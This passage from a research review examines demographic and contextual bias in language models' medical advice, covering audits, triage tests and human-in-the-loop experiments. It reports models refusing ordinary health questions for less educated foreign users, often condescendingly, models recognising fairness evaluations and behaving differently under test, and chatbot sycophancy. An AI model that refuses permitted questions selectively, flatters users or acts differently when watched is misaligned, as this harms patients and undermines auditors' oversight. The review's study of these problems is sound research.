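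z = (70 − 50) / √(70 + 50) = 20 / √120 = 1.83.

This corresponds to p = 0.07, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, the auditor would report no significant bias. With 10,000 pairs and the same percentages, z would be 5.8 and the result would be highly significant. Two audits can therefore measure the same gap and reach opposite verdicts because one tested more pairs.

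Now suppose that 9% of answers change when the auditor simply runs the same prompt again. About 90 of the 120 flips are then what noise alone would produce. The other 30 still matter, because the flip rate is a poor measure of small effects. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (change in probability)².

If being a man raises a patient's chance of admission from 50% to 60%, the noise floor is 50% for women and 48% for men, an average of 49%. The expected flip rate is 49% plus 0.1² (1%), or 50%. The 10-point bias raises the flip rate by only one point, so a model can be biased even when its flip rate is close to the noise floor.

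The same formula can reveal effects that cancel out on average. In the auditor's example, the flip rate is 3 points above the noise floor, and the square root of 0.03 is about 0.17. Gender would therefore typically have to shift the chance of admission in an individual case by about 17 points, although the average shift is only 2, so it would be helping men in some cases and women in others. But with 1,000 pairs, the flip rate has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the auditor would need to run each case more times to be sure.

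Few of the audits that found bias report how much each decision varies when the same case is rerun. Omar and colleagues reran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between repetitions. But Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that overall results can stay stable while many individual answers change.

Noise doesn't explain every positive result. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* first checked whether models gave the same ratings when rerun, and excluded one that repeated its ratings exactly only 3.7% of the time. MedGemma-27B, which was kept, changed its urgency rating in about 40% of cases when the researchers varied a demographic detail. It lowered the rating in 31% of cases and raised it in 9%, whereas noise alone should produce about as many changes in each direction. The added details clearly had an effect, although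 some of it might come from adding any sentence at all.

### Rating, ranking and recognised tests

The form of the question might also explain why audits disagree. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had models allocate charitable aid. The models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of these applicants when ranking several appeals side by side. If this reversal held generally, an auditor could find bias in either direction depending on the format they chose.

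*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looked for the reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. The study sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications in each field came from 12 basic profiles, and only the names signalled race and gender. The models rated the applications from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on each one, or ranked them in sets of four.

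The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. For triage, the evidence from ratings is strong. Black and White patients' scores differed by 0.003 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to +0.021. The evidence from ranking is much weaker, because the triage test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.23 of a place or more, and the largest racial gap in ranking in *FairFund-Bench* was 0.067 of a place. The models could also give tied ranks, so the test does not show how they would rank similar patients if ties were not allowed.

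Being listed first moved applicants up by 0.11 of a place on average. In standardised units, this was about twice the largest effect of race or gender (0.094 against 0.049), but the margin of error was too wide to show that order mattered more.

The researchers also caught a false result in their own work. One reworded version of the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

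Another worry is that models detect an audit and show less bias during it. When the four applications in a set were identical except for names from different racial groups, the models ranked them all equal every time. Identical content, rather than concealed bias, may explain these ties, because the models also tied every set in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

How often the models recognised a test depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the identical sets as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the sets in which the researchers had disguised the comparison by varying the applications' quality. When given multiple-choice options, they called 70% of the disguised sets fairness tests, but also 74% of similar sets that compared no demographic groups, so the options themselves probably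 suggested the answer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that frontier models can often recognise an evaluation, but that a question which reveals this well in one model may work no better than chance in another.

Recognizing that it is being tested could make a model look fairer. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied a different bias, in which a model's own values skew its answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced that bias in almost all the models tested. Still, such recognition is probably not the main reason that some medical audits find no bias. Most of them present one patient at a time, and the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested never described, in their own words, an application shown alone as a fairness test. However, a stated race might be more noticeable than the names used in their study.

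### A pain audit that found almost nothing

Young and Matthews designed their pain audit to avoid several of these problems. They tested 17 models, some under more than one setting, such as extended reasoning on or off, for a total of 24 configurations. All 24 assessed six cases that the researchers had drafted with an AI model's help, and 17 of the configurations also assessed 50 cases that a clinician had written for Q-Pain, an earlier test of bias. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the prompt either stated this or signalled it with a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioids.

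The researchers left out the patient's own pain rating because, in a pilot that included it, the four models copied the number in 61% to 100% of their answers. A test that included the rating would show almost no bias in any model, because the model would not be assessing the pain.

The main tests compared each of the other seven identities with a White man who had the same case. The largest gap in pain ratings on the clinician's cases was 0.17 points, far below the two-point change that doctors usually consider important. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt, by a median of half a percentage point.

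The number of comparisons creates a problem of its own. If 1,386 comparisons were independent and no real differences existed, about 5% of them, or 69, would still fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. In the audit, 25 did. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with

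0.05 × k / 1,386.

The procedure orders the results from smallest p-value to largest and accepts every result up to the last one that meets its limit. To pass alone, a result would need a p-value below 0.000036. None of the 1,386 results passed.

That headline number is weaker evidence than it seems, because 672 of the comparisons used only the six drafted cases. The test calculated how often a gap at least as large would arise if the sign of each case's difference were random. Six cases allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value was 2/64, or 0.031. These comparisons therefore had practically no chance of passing, however biased the models were. The informative comparisons are the other 714, which used the clinician's 50 cases.

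A milder correction, which counted only the seven comparisons for the same model, question and type of cue, left six significant differences. All six favoured Black patients and appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. Young and Matthews suggest that safety training may make models especially careful when race is stated explicitly, but they did not test this.

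Recommendations differed far more between models than between patients. For the same White men, Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. Gemma recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often when a commercial provider ran it at full precision than when the researchers ran a compressed copy. The provider's software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause. A hospital's choice of model and settings could therefore affect a patient's treatment more than the patient's race.

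The audit's results are less certain for opioids than for pain ratings. With the six drafted cases, it could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points between groups. With the clinician's 50 cases, it could rule out gaps larger than 10 points for most comparisons, but across all of them it could only rule out gaps larger than about 16. Among the emergency patients described earlier, the gap between men and women was 11 points. For some models and groups, the audit therefore can't rule out an opioid disparity as large as one found among human clinicians.

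The cases may also have been too clear-cut. In all 50, the clinician recommended offering the opioid at the low dose, and nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men. In the dizziness test, identity mattered most when the symptoms were ambiguous. A harder pain test would include patients for whom an opioid is a doubtful choice, and check whether models offer one to some groups more often than others.

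### Has safety training hidden the bias or reduced it?

Fine-tuning against openly prejudiced answers may have reduced the bias in models' advice, or it may have hidden a bias that subtler tests can still find. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known tests for hidden bias. On a standard benchmark, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information in 98% of ambiguous questions about social groups. But when the researchers asked it to label a list of words "black" or "white", it chose "white" for all eight pleasant words and "black" for all eight unpleasant ones.

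They scored such answers with a simple formula:

association score = (share of group A's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit it) − 1.

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means every word went to the stereotypical group. If 3 of 7 words given to women and 6 of 7 given to men fit a stereotype, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to medicine. It tested ten models in mid-2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek models, with 24 sets of groups and words. The average score was 0.38 overall, 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. GPT-4o scored 0.997 on one set because it almost always linked Black patients with words such as "non-compliant" and White patients with words that mean the opposite.

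In a second test, models had to make decisions. For example, a model might have to invent two patients, one Black and one White, and decide which was more likely to be "adherent" and which "resistant". About 66% of the valid decisions followed the stereotype, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. Race is the only information given about the two patients, so the forced choice probably exaggerates any slight bias, as in the anorexia test. Doctors and patients would seldom ask for advice in that form.

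The associations also predicted the decisions poorly. Socioeconomic status had one of the highest association scores but the lowest decision score, 0.12 on a scale where 0 is unbiased. On health insurance, GPT-4o had the maximum association score of 1.0, but its decisions leaned slightly against the stereotype (−0.16).

The study's figures contradict its summary, which states that stronger associations predicted discriminatory decisions. For race, the odds ratio in DeepSeek's answers was 0.166, so each one-point rise in the association score went with 83% lower odds of a discriminatory decision. Jia and colleagues suggest that obvious bias triggers a safety filter while subtle bias does not. They did not test that explanation, and an error in coding one of the variables could produce the same pattern. Bai, Wang and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-4, where the odds rose 2.7-fold for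 each extra point.

The evidence from hospital cases conflicts as well. Jia and colleagues report a "90% bias rate" in GPT-4o's recommendations after changing the demographic labels in case reports from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records. But a study by Cameron Young and colleagues, as summarised by Young and Matthews, used 40 cases from the same database and found that race and sex made no difference to GPT-4's and Gemini's pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

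Results on Q-Pain support the view that bias has shrunk. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate modern safety training, treated race and gender groups differently on this dataset. The newer models in the pain audit did not measurably disadvantage minority patients on its cases. If safety training had only taught them to be careful with stated labels, names should have brought the old disparity back, but they did not. However, Tonneau and colleagues found that models often do not reliably infer race from names, which weakens this argument.

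The results of tests for hidden bias also depend on the test's format. GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when Bai, Wang and colleagues asked it about one person than when it had to compare two people. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health ask about one person, so the advice they get is probably less biased than the comparisons suggest. Comparisons are more relevant to a hospital that uses a model to decide which of several patients to see first.

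Racial bias in advice on short questions about clear physical complaints has probably shrunk, rather than just become harder to see. Models still associate groups with stereotypes, but researchers have not shown that these associations reliably skew medical advice. The evidence is less reassuring for ambiguous psychiatric symptoms and some social circumstances. In a triage test by Jarrett and colleagues (also summarised by Young and Matthews), models changed patients' priority in harmful ways when the record mentioned homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance.

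## How the setting of use changes the advice

Most audits change the patient's identity and keep the rest of the prompt fixed. In real use, prompts also differ in spelling, tone and language, doctors describe a case differently from patients, and a prompt may contain a relative's opinion or an old clinical note. Any of these features can change a model's advice, which creates a bias between groups when the feature is more common in one group's prompts.

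### Typos, slang and hesitant wording

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested how the writing style of patient notes affects the care that LLMs recommend. The researchers used an LLM to alter copies of thousands of notes while keeping the clinical facts the same. The nine kinds of change included typos, extra spaces, hesitant or dramatic wording, and swapped or missing gender markers. Four models, including GPT-4 and a smaller medical model, then decided whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or get something like a lab test. The researchers compared these decisions with those of clinicians.

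MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that all nine alterations made the models 7 to 9 percent more likely to advise patients to manage at home. Slang and dramatic expressions had the largest effect. The article doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If a model had told 30% of patients to stay at home, a relative increase of 8% would raise the figure to about 32%, while an increase of 8 points would raise it to 38%.

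The models also made about 7% more errors for women, and wrongly told more women than men to stay at home. This gap remained when the researchers removed every gender cue, so something else in the notes must have caused it, such as the illness or how the patient described it. The models may have inferred gender from such details, since Gourabathina and colleagues also found gaps between patients the models took to be men and those they took to be women. In follow-up work by the same team, the same alterations did not affect human clinicians' accuracy.

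The researchers chose the alterations to imitate particular patients. Typos and extra spaces stood for people with limited English or little experience of technology, and hesitant wording for people with health anxiety. They did not collect messages from such people, so the study measures the effect of a style and leaves open how often each group uses it. The gap between two groups depends on both:

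gap = (share of group A's messages with the feature − share of group B's) × effect of the feature.

If typos raise the rate of stay-at-home advice by 8 percentage points, and they appear in 40% of one group's messages and 10% of another's, the two groups' rates will differ by 0.3 × 8, or 2.4 points. The same arithmetic applies to the effects of dialect described earlier.

### Less education, weaker English and other languages

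A model may also answer differently because of what it has learned about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, country and command of English. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all gave fewer right answers to users with less education or weaker English. On the science questions, GPT-4's drop in accuracy for these users was not significant. Accuracy was generally lowest for users with both disadvantages.

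Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was foreign and had little education, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. Its refusals to less educated users from Iran or Russia included questions about anatomy, women's health and drugs, although it answered the same questions for other people.

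These were quiz questions, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of any gap in today's health advice. An LLM wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such biographies tend towards caricature, which may have exaggerated the effect. Few users introduce themselves like this, but a chatbot that stores facts about its users may receive a similar description with every question.

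In a small test reported in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a persistent headache with blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model rated the symptoms almost equally severe in every language, between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. Yet it recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and in none of the Japanese or Hindi runs. A difference this large, 9 of 30 against 0 of 30, would arise by chance only about once in 500 tests.

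When translated back into English, the Japanese prompt produced about the same emergency rate as the original English prompt, so poor translation does not explain the difference. The patient's location seems to matter more. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the emergency rate by up to 77 percentage points for prompts in languages other than English. Placing the patient in Tokyo lowered the English rate from 30% to 6.7% (2 of 30), though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

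Wong concludes that the model guesses the patient's country from the language. If so, some of the difference could be sensible, because emergency rooms are not the usual first stop in every country. But the guess is wrong for a Hindi speaker in Chicago, who may get advice meant for someone in India. The test covers one model and one set of symptoms, and it has no agreed right answer, so it cannot show which rate is best. Telling the chatbot where the patient is would be an easy precaution.

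### Clinicians, caregivers and patients

The user's role also changes the advice. Flathers and colleagues wrote each of their 19 mental health cases as a clinician's chart note, a caregiver's account of a relative and a patient's own message. They paired each version with five questions and put every prompt to each of 41 models three times, which produced 35,055 answers.

The clearest example concerns binge-eating disorder, for which lisdexamfetamine is the only drug with approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

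| Share of answers | Clinician | Caregiver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised consulting a professional (all cases and questions) | 66% | 95% | 95% |
| Recommended lisdexamfetamine when asked "What would you recommend?" | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Recommended lisdexamfetamine when asked about medication | 91% | 83% | 79% |

On the open question, 25 of the 41 models always recommended the drug to the clinician and never to the patient. When the researchers asked 29 of the models to score treatments from −3 to +3, the models did not rate the drug as less suitable for patients. The 20 that had never recommended it to patients on the open question gave it an average score of +2.2 for patients. The pattern was similar for two antipsychotics that doctors sometimes add to treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The models recommended them in about 84% of answers to clinicians and in 13% to 19%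 of answers to everyone else. The models also gave doses to clinicians far more often.

Some of this caution is reasonable. A patient who is about to see a psychiatrist can hear about the drug there, and knowing the dose is of little use to someone who cannot prescribe. People with no appointment lose out, because they may never learn that a treatment exists unless they ask about medication by name. A patient who knows clinical shorthand might get the fuller answer, which would favour the well educated.

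However, the test doesn't isolate the user's role. The diagnosis appeared in the clinician's version of all 17 cases that involved a disorder, but in six of the caregiver's versions and seven of the patient's. The patient's version also contained misspellings and missing punctuation. A missing diagnosis can't fully explain the results for lisdexamfetamine, at least, because most models suggested the drug from the patient's own description once the question mentioned medication. A cleaner test would use the same diagnosis and spelling for all three users.

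### When a relative plays the symptoms down

People often pass on what others have told them, and this can affect advice about emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch in January. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as lab results or vital signs. They ran each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, which produced 960 answers. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as having no insurance, and whether a friend or relative made light of the symptoms.

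Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from care at home to going to the emergency department now. Three doctors had set the right level using clinical guidelines. In half of the cases they accepted two neighbouring levels because both were reasonable.

The remark made a difference only in these borderline cases. The advice differed from ChatGPT Health's original answer in 13.3% of the variants with the remark and 3.3% of those without it. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The two percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares variants of the same case.

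The odds ratio makes the direction of the changes look clearer than it is. There were 240 borderline answers with the remark and 240 without, so the percentages correspond to 32 and 8 changed answers. Only 21 of these 40 moved towards less urgent care, so at most 21 of the 32 changes with the remark, about two thirds, followed the relative's opinion. The remark seems to have made the advice less consistent as much as it pushed it towards that opinion. Only 3 of the 480 borderline answers were unsafe by the doctors' standard, meaning they fell below the lowest acceptable level.

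Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect, but the test could easily have missed one. The odds ratio for under-triage of Black patients was 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so their true odds of under-triage could be anywhere from about half to more than seven times those of White patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the result does not demonstrate equity. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the variants rarely changed the answer, so the 960 tests were not really separate.

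Findings such as lab results mattered much more than identity. In the cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health was right 78% of the time when it was given such findings and 55% of the time when it wasn't. So people who have had recent tests or own a blood pressure monitor would tend to get better advice than people who can only describe how they feel.

The extra information could also do harm. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis line banner appeared in all 16 variants without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the results had no bearing on the danger. The team tested more such cases, 14 in total, and the banner appeared in only four. In one of those four, it appeared more often with test results than without. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the alerts as inverted relative to risk, because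 they appeared more reliably for people who mentioned no method of suicide than for those who named one.

### What the 52% figure measures

The test became known mainly for finding that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. That was 33 of 64 answers, all about four cases: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and in all 28 ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It made no errors in 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions.

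OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while the company improved the product's safety. OpenAI had also said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. That disclaimer is a weak defence, since people will ask about emergencies anyway. The point about conversations is stronger, because the researchers' instructions forbade clarifying questions.

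In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but left out the remark and the barrier to care. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergencies.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
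| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |

The free-text answers that counted as errors all recommended seeing a doctor soon, and many said to go the same day. They often told the patient to take a reading first and go to the emergency department if it was high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free-text answers contained such a condition, and 37% asked the patient a question. A grader who has to reduce such an answer to a single letter has to leave out the condition. The doctor who checked a sample of the grading also disagreed that the asthma case clearly required the emergency department.

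The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use. But the replication does not show that the product is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself and ended each conversation after one answer. Conditional advice also works better for some people than for others. "Go now if your ketones are high" helps a patient who has a meter at home, understands the instruction and writes back.

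### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

A triage decision has two parts, an estimate of the danger and a judgement about which mistake is worse. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated the two using the ChatGPT Health cases. If r is the cost of a missed emergency divided by the cost of a needless referral, the best policy is to send the patient to hospital whenever

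probability of an emergency > 1 / (1 + r).

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referring someone is a 1 in 11 chance of an emergency, or about 9%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a needless referral is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, it is about 91%.

The researchers asked each model for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a decision in another, then worked out the value of r that best explained its decisions. The models' probabilities ranked the cases well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, the models with high reasoning settings gave the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, had caught only 48% of the emergencies while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital needlessly.

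Researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral. The share of emergencies it caught then rose by roughly half, with no increase in needless referrals. Much of the under-triage may therefore reflect a high threshold for referral rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

Priorities probably don't explain everything, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of needless referrals. Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce the product's hidden instructions, and their main result rests on the same four emergency cases as the 52% figure. In a larger set of cases, where borderline ones also counted as emergencies, the ranking was less accurate, at 88% to 94%, and stating how serious each kind of error was improved the share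 of emergencies caught by about 30%.

Thresholds also help explain why small cues matter most in borderline cases, as in the dizziness test. If the threshold is 9% and a relative's remark lowers the estimated danger by 4 percentage points, the advice changes for a patient at 12% but not for one at 80%.

A model can disadvantage a group in two ways. It may underestimate the group's risk, or it may estimate the risk correctly but set a higher threshold for sending the group's members to hospital. Better medical knowledge might correct the first fault but not the second. Researchers could find out which fault a model has by asking it for probabilities and decisions separately, changing only the patient's identity.

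### Stigmatising sentences in clinical notes

When a clinician pastes a note into a prompt, the model also receives the previous clinician's opinion of the patient. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote a neutral case for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, liver cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, which causes chronic pain without a clear test result. They then replaced up to 21 passages with wording that doubted, blamed or demeaned the patient. For instance, they changed "Still has 10/10 pain" to say that the patient "is insisting" that the pain is 10/10.

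The models chose among four treatment options. The researchers scored the option with the least care 0, the two intermediate options 50 and the option with the most care 100. Each model answered 1,920 prompts per condition, covering 15 versions of the note and 128 combinations of name, age and other characteristics.

All nine models tended to recommend less care when the note contained stigmatising wording. A single such sentence caused a significant shift, and more sentences caused larger ones. Expressions of doubt reduced recommended treatment most, and the reduction was largest for patients with fibromyalgia, perhaps because no lab result contradicts a sceptical note. In earlier experiments that Huang and colleagues cite, clinicians also treated patients less actively after reading stigmatising notes.

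The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's race, gender or age. This comparison is somewhat uneven, because a note with 21 altered passages differs from the original far more than a note with a new name. Some replacements also changed what a reader would reasonably conclude. For the same test, the neutral note describes movement limited by discomfort and the stigmatising note records "poor effort", which a careful doctor might treat as different findings. The scoring also assumes that more care is better, which is doubtful for a choice between doses of an opioid.

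Even so, the result shows a gap in the usual audits. A model could make no use of race and still recommend less care for Black patients if their notes contained more doubt or blame. An auditor who changes only the race in a neutral note would not detect this. In the emergency psychiatry study described earlier, Black patients' notes contained a larger share of negative sentences.

### How a bias could feed on itself

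The effects described so far each involve a single answer. An effect could grow if the answer influences the next prompt, which can happen in at least three ways.

The simplest problem is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its user. Someone whose doctors have often dismissed their pain may tell a chatbot that the pain is probably nothing. If the chatbot agrees, the person stays at home and nobody records an illness. The person has one more reason to play down the next symptom, and the medical records used to train later models understate the need for care. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning encourages such agreement because raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

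Researchers have measured parts of this loop. Moore and colleagues found that models often went along with delusions. The ChatGPT Health test measured the effect of a relative's opinion. If the model had simply agreed with the relative, almost all the answers that changed would have moved towards less urgent care, and that did not happen. Neither study compared how readily models agree with different groups of patients.

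Stored memories could carry a chatbot's judgement of a user into later conversations. If it saves a note that the user worries a lot about their health, it may receive that note with every later question, including one about real chest pain. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that memory features could worsen the treatment of already disadvantaged groups, but their experiment measured only the effect of a ready-made biography. Tonneau and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by using real earlier conversations, which usually produced almost no racial gap. Both experiments gave the chatbot the stored text, so they don't show whether it would save different things about different people.

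AI-written notes could pass a bias from one clinician to the next. Suppose that every visit adds one doubting phrase to a patient's record, and that an AI system drafts each new note from the previous one and keeps a share k of the old phrases. After many visits the number of phrases settles at

1 / (1 − k).

If the system drops all the old phrases, each note has one stigmatising phrase. The number per note approaches 2 if the system keeps half of the old phrases and 10 if it keeps 90%. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, more stigmatising sentences reduced care further, so the patient would tend to get worse advice over time even if no clinician became more prejudiced.

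The experiment also hints at the value of k. The researchers told four of the models to rewrite the notes in neutral language before making a decision, and defined the wording to remove. This reduced the bias less than having the models reason at greater length, which helped only partly. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble recognising stigmatising language even though it affects their decisions. A system that drafts notes without that instruction might keep more of the stigmatising language, but estimating k would require following real records through several rounds of drafting.

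## Effects on clinicians, patients and services

Many researchers have tested models for bias, but few have studied whether people act on biased advice. The main evidence on people comes from two experiments that varied the patient's identity while participants received AI advice, one comparison of mental health services with and without a chatbot, and several surveys. The experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-4, neither of which is a recent model.

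### Orders and warnings in a mental health crisis

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people follow biased advice. In an online experiment in 2021, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency. For every call, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions said to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether he was White or Black, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

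One group decided without AI. The other four saw advice from either an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, or a version that the researchers had fine-tuned to suggest calling the police much more often for Black or Muslim men. Some of these participants saw a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw only a flag on calls that the model classified as carrying a risk of violence.

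The table gives the odds ratios for calling the police. A value of 1 means that the man's identity made no difference.

| Advice | Clinicians: Black v White | Clinicians: Muslim v not mentioned | Non-experts: Black v White | Non-experts: Muslim v not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
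| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four figures for biased recommendations are statistically significant. If clinicians called the police for 30 of 100 White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40 of 100 Black men. Clinical experience gave little or no protection.

The effect of biased advice depended heavily on its form. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so (odds ratio 2.82), while a biased flag had no measurable effect (0.87). Clinicians did respond to unbiased flags (1.57), so they weren't ignoring flags altogether. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased flags had no effect because the model flagged more calls than clinicians found reasonable.

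The evidence that flags prevent racial bias is weaker than it looks in the table, because a significant result in one row and a non-significant result in another don't prove that the two rows differ. For clinicians' decisions about Black men, a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives p ≈ 0.25 for the difference between biased recommendations and biased flags, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For Muslim men, the same calculation gives p ≈ 0.03. The difference in how closely clinicians followed the advice is far too large to be due to chance.

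The researchers built the bias into the model, so the experiment shows what badly biased advice can do, not how common such advice is. They also stated the man's race, which may have put participants on their guard. If a name or voice had suggested his race instead, participants might have shown bias even without AI. Flags may suit clinicians better than patients, who often ask a chatbot because they can't judge the risk themselves.

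The influence of a biased system may also outlast its use. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments with a simulated image diagnosis task, in which people who had worked with a faulty AI system repeated its errors when they later worked alone. The errors concerned images of tissue, though, and were unrelated to who the patient was.

### Doctors who saw different patients and the same advice

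The other experiment is more reassuring but narrower. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half the doctors saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, both following the same script. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after getting help from GPT-4.

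| Average score | White man | Black woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4's help | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After GPT-4's help | 65% | 80% | 15 points |
| Improvement | 18 points | 18 points | |

Doctors' answers improved about equally for both patients, so they remained better for the Black woman, whereas an earlier study with the same case had found bias in doctors' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study may have been more careful because a researcher was watching, or that bias among doctors may not be consistent.

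For two of the four questions, every doctor saw the same prepared answer from GPT-4, regardless of the patient. The trial therefore mainly tested whether doctors accept good advice as readily for a Black woman as for a White man. With only one case and 25 doctors per patient, it could have missed a moderate difference. The patients differed in both race and sex, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Because every doctor received AI help, it also can't rule out that some of the improvement came from the chance to reconsider their answers.

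Both experiments suggest that clinicians often follow AI advice, so the quality of that advice matters. In the chest pain case the advice helped, because only 12% of the doctors had initially chosen to send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% had chosen a stress test within two to three days and 26% a return visit in a week. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, however, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test. A hospital that tested the tool in 2023 could have been relying on different advice a year later.

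### A referral chatbot in England

AI can also affect who gets care. NHS Talking Therapies, the English public service for anxiety and depression, lets people refer themselves. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users*, a study of four south London boroughs, found that people from ethnic minorities were less likely than White British people to refer themselves. Most minority groups were also less likely to be assessed after a referral, or treated after an assessment.

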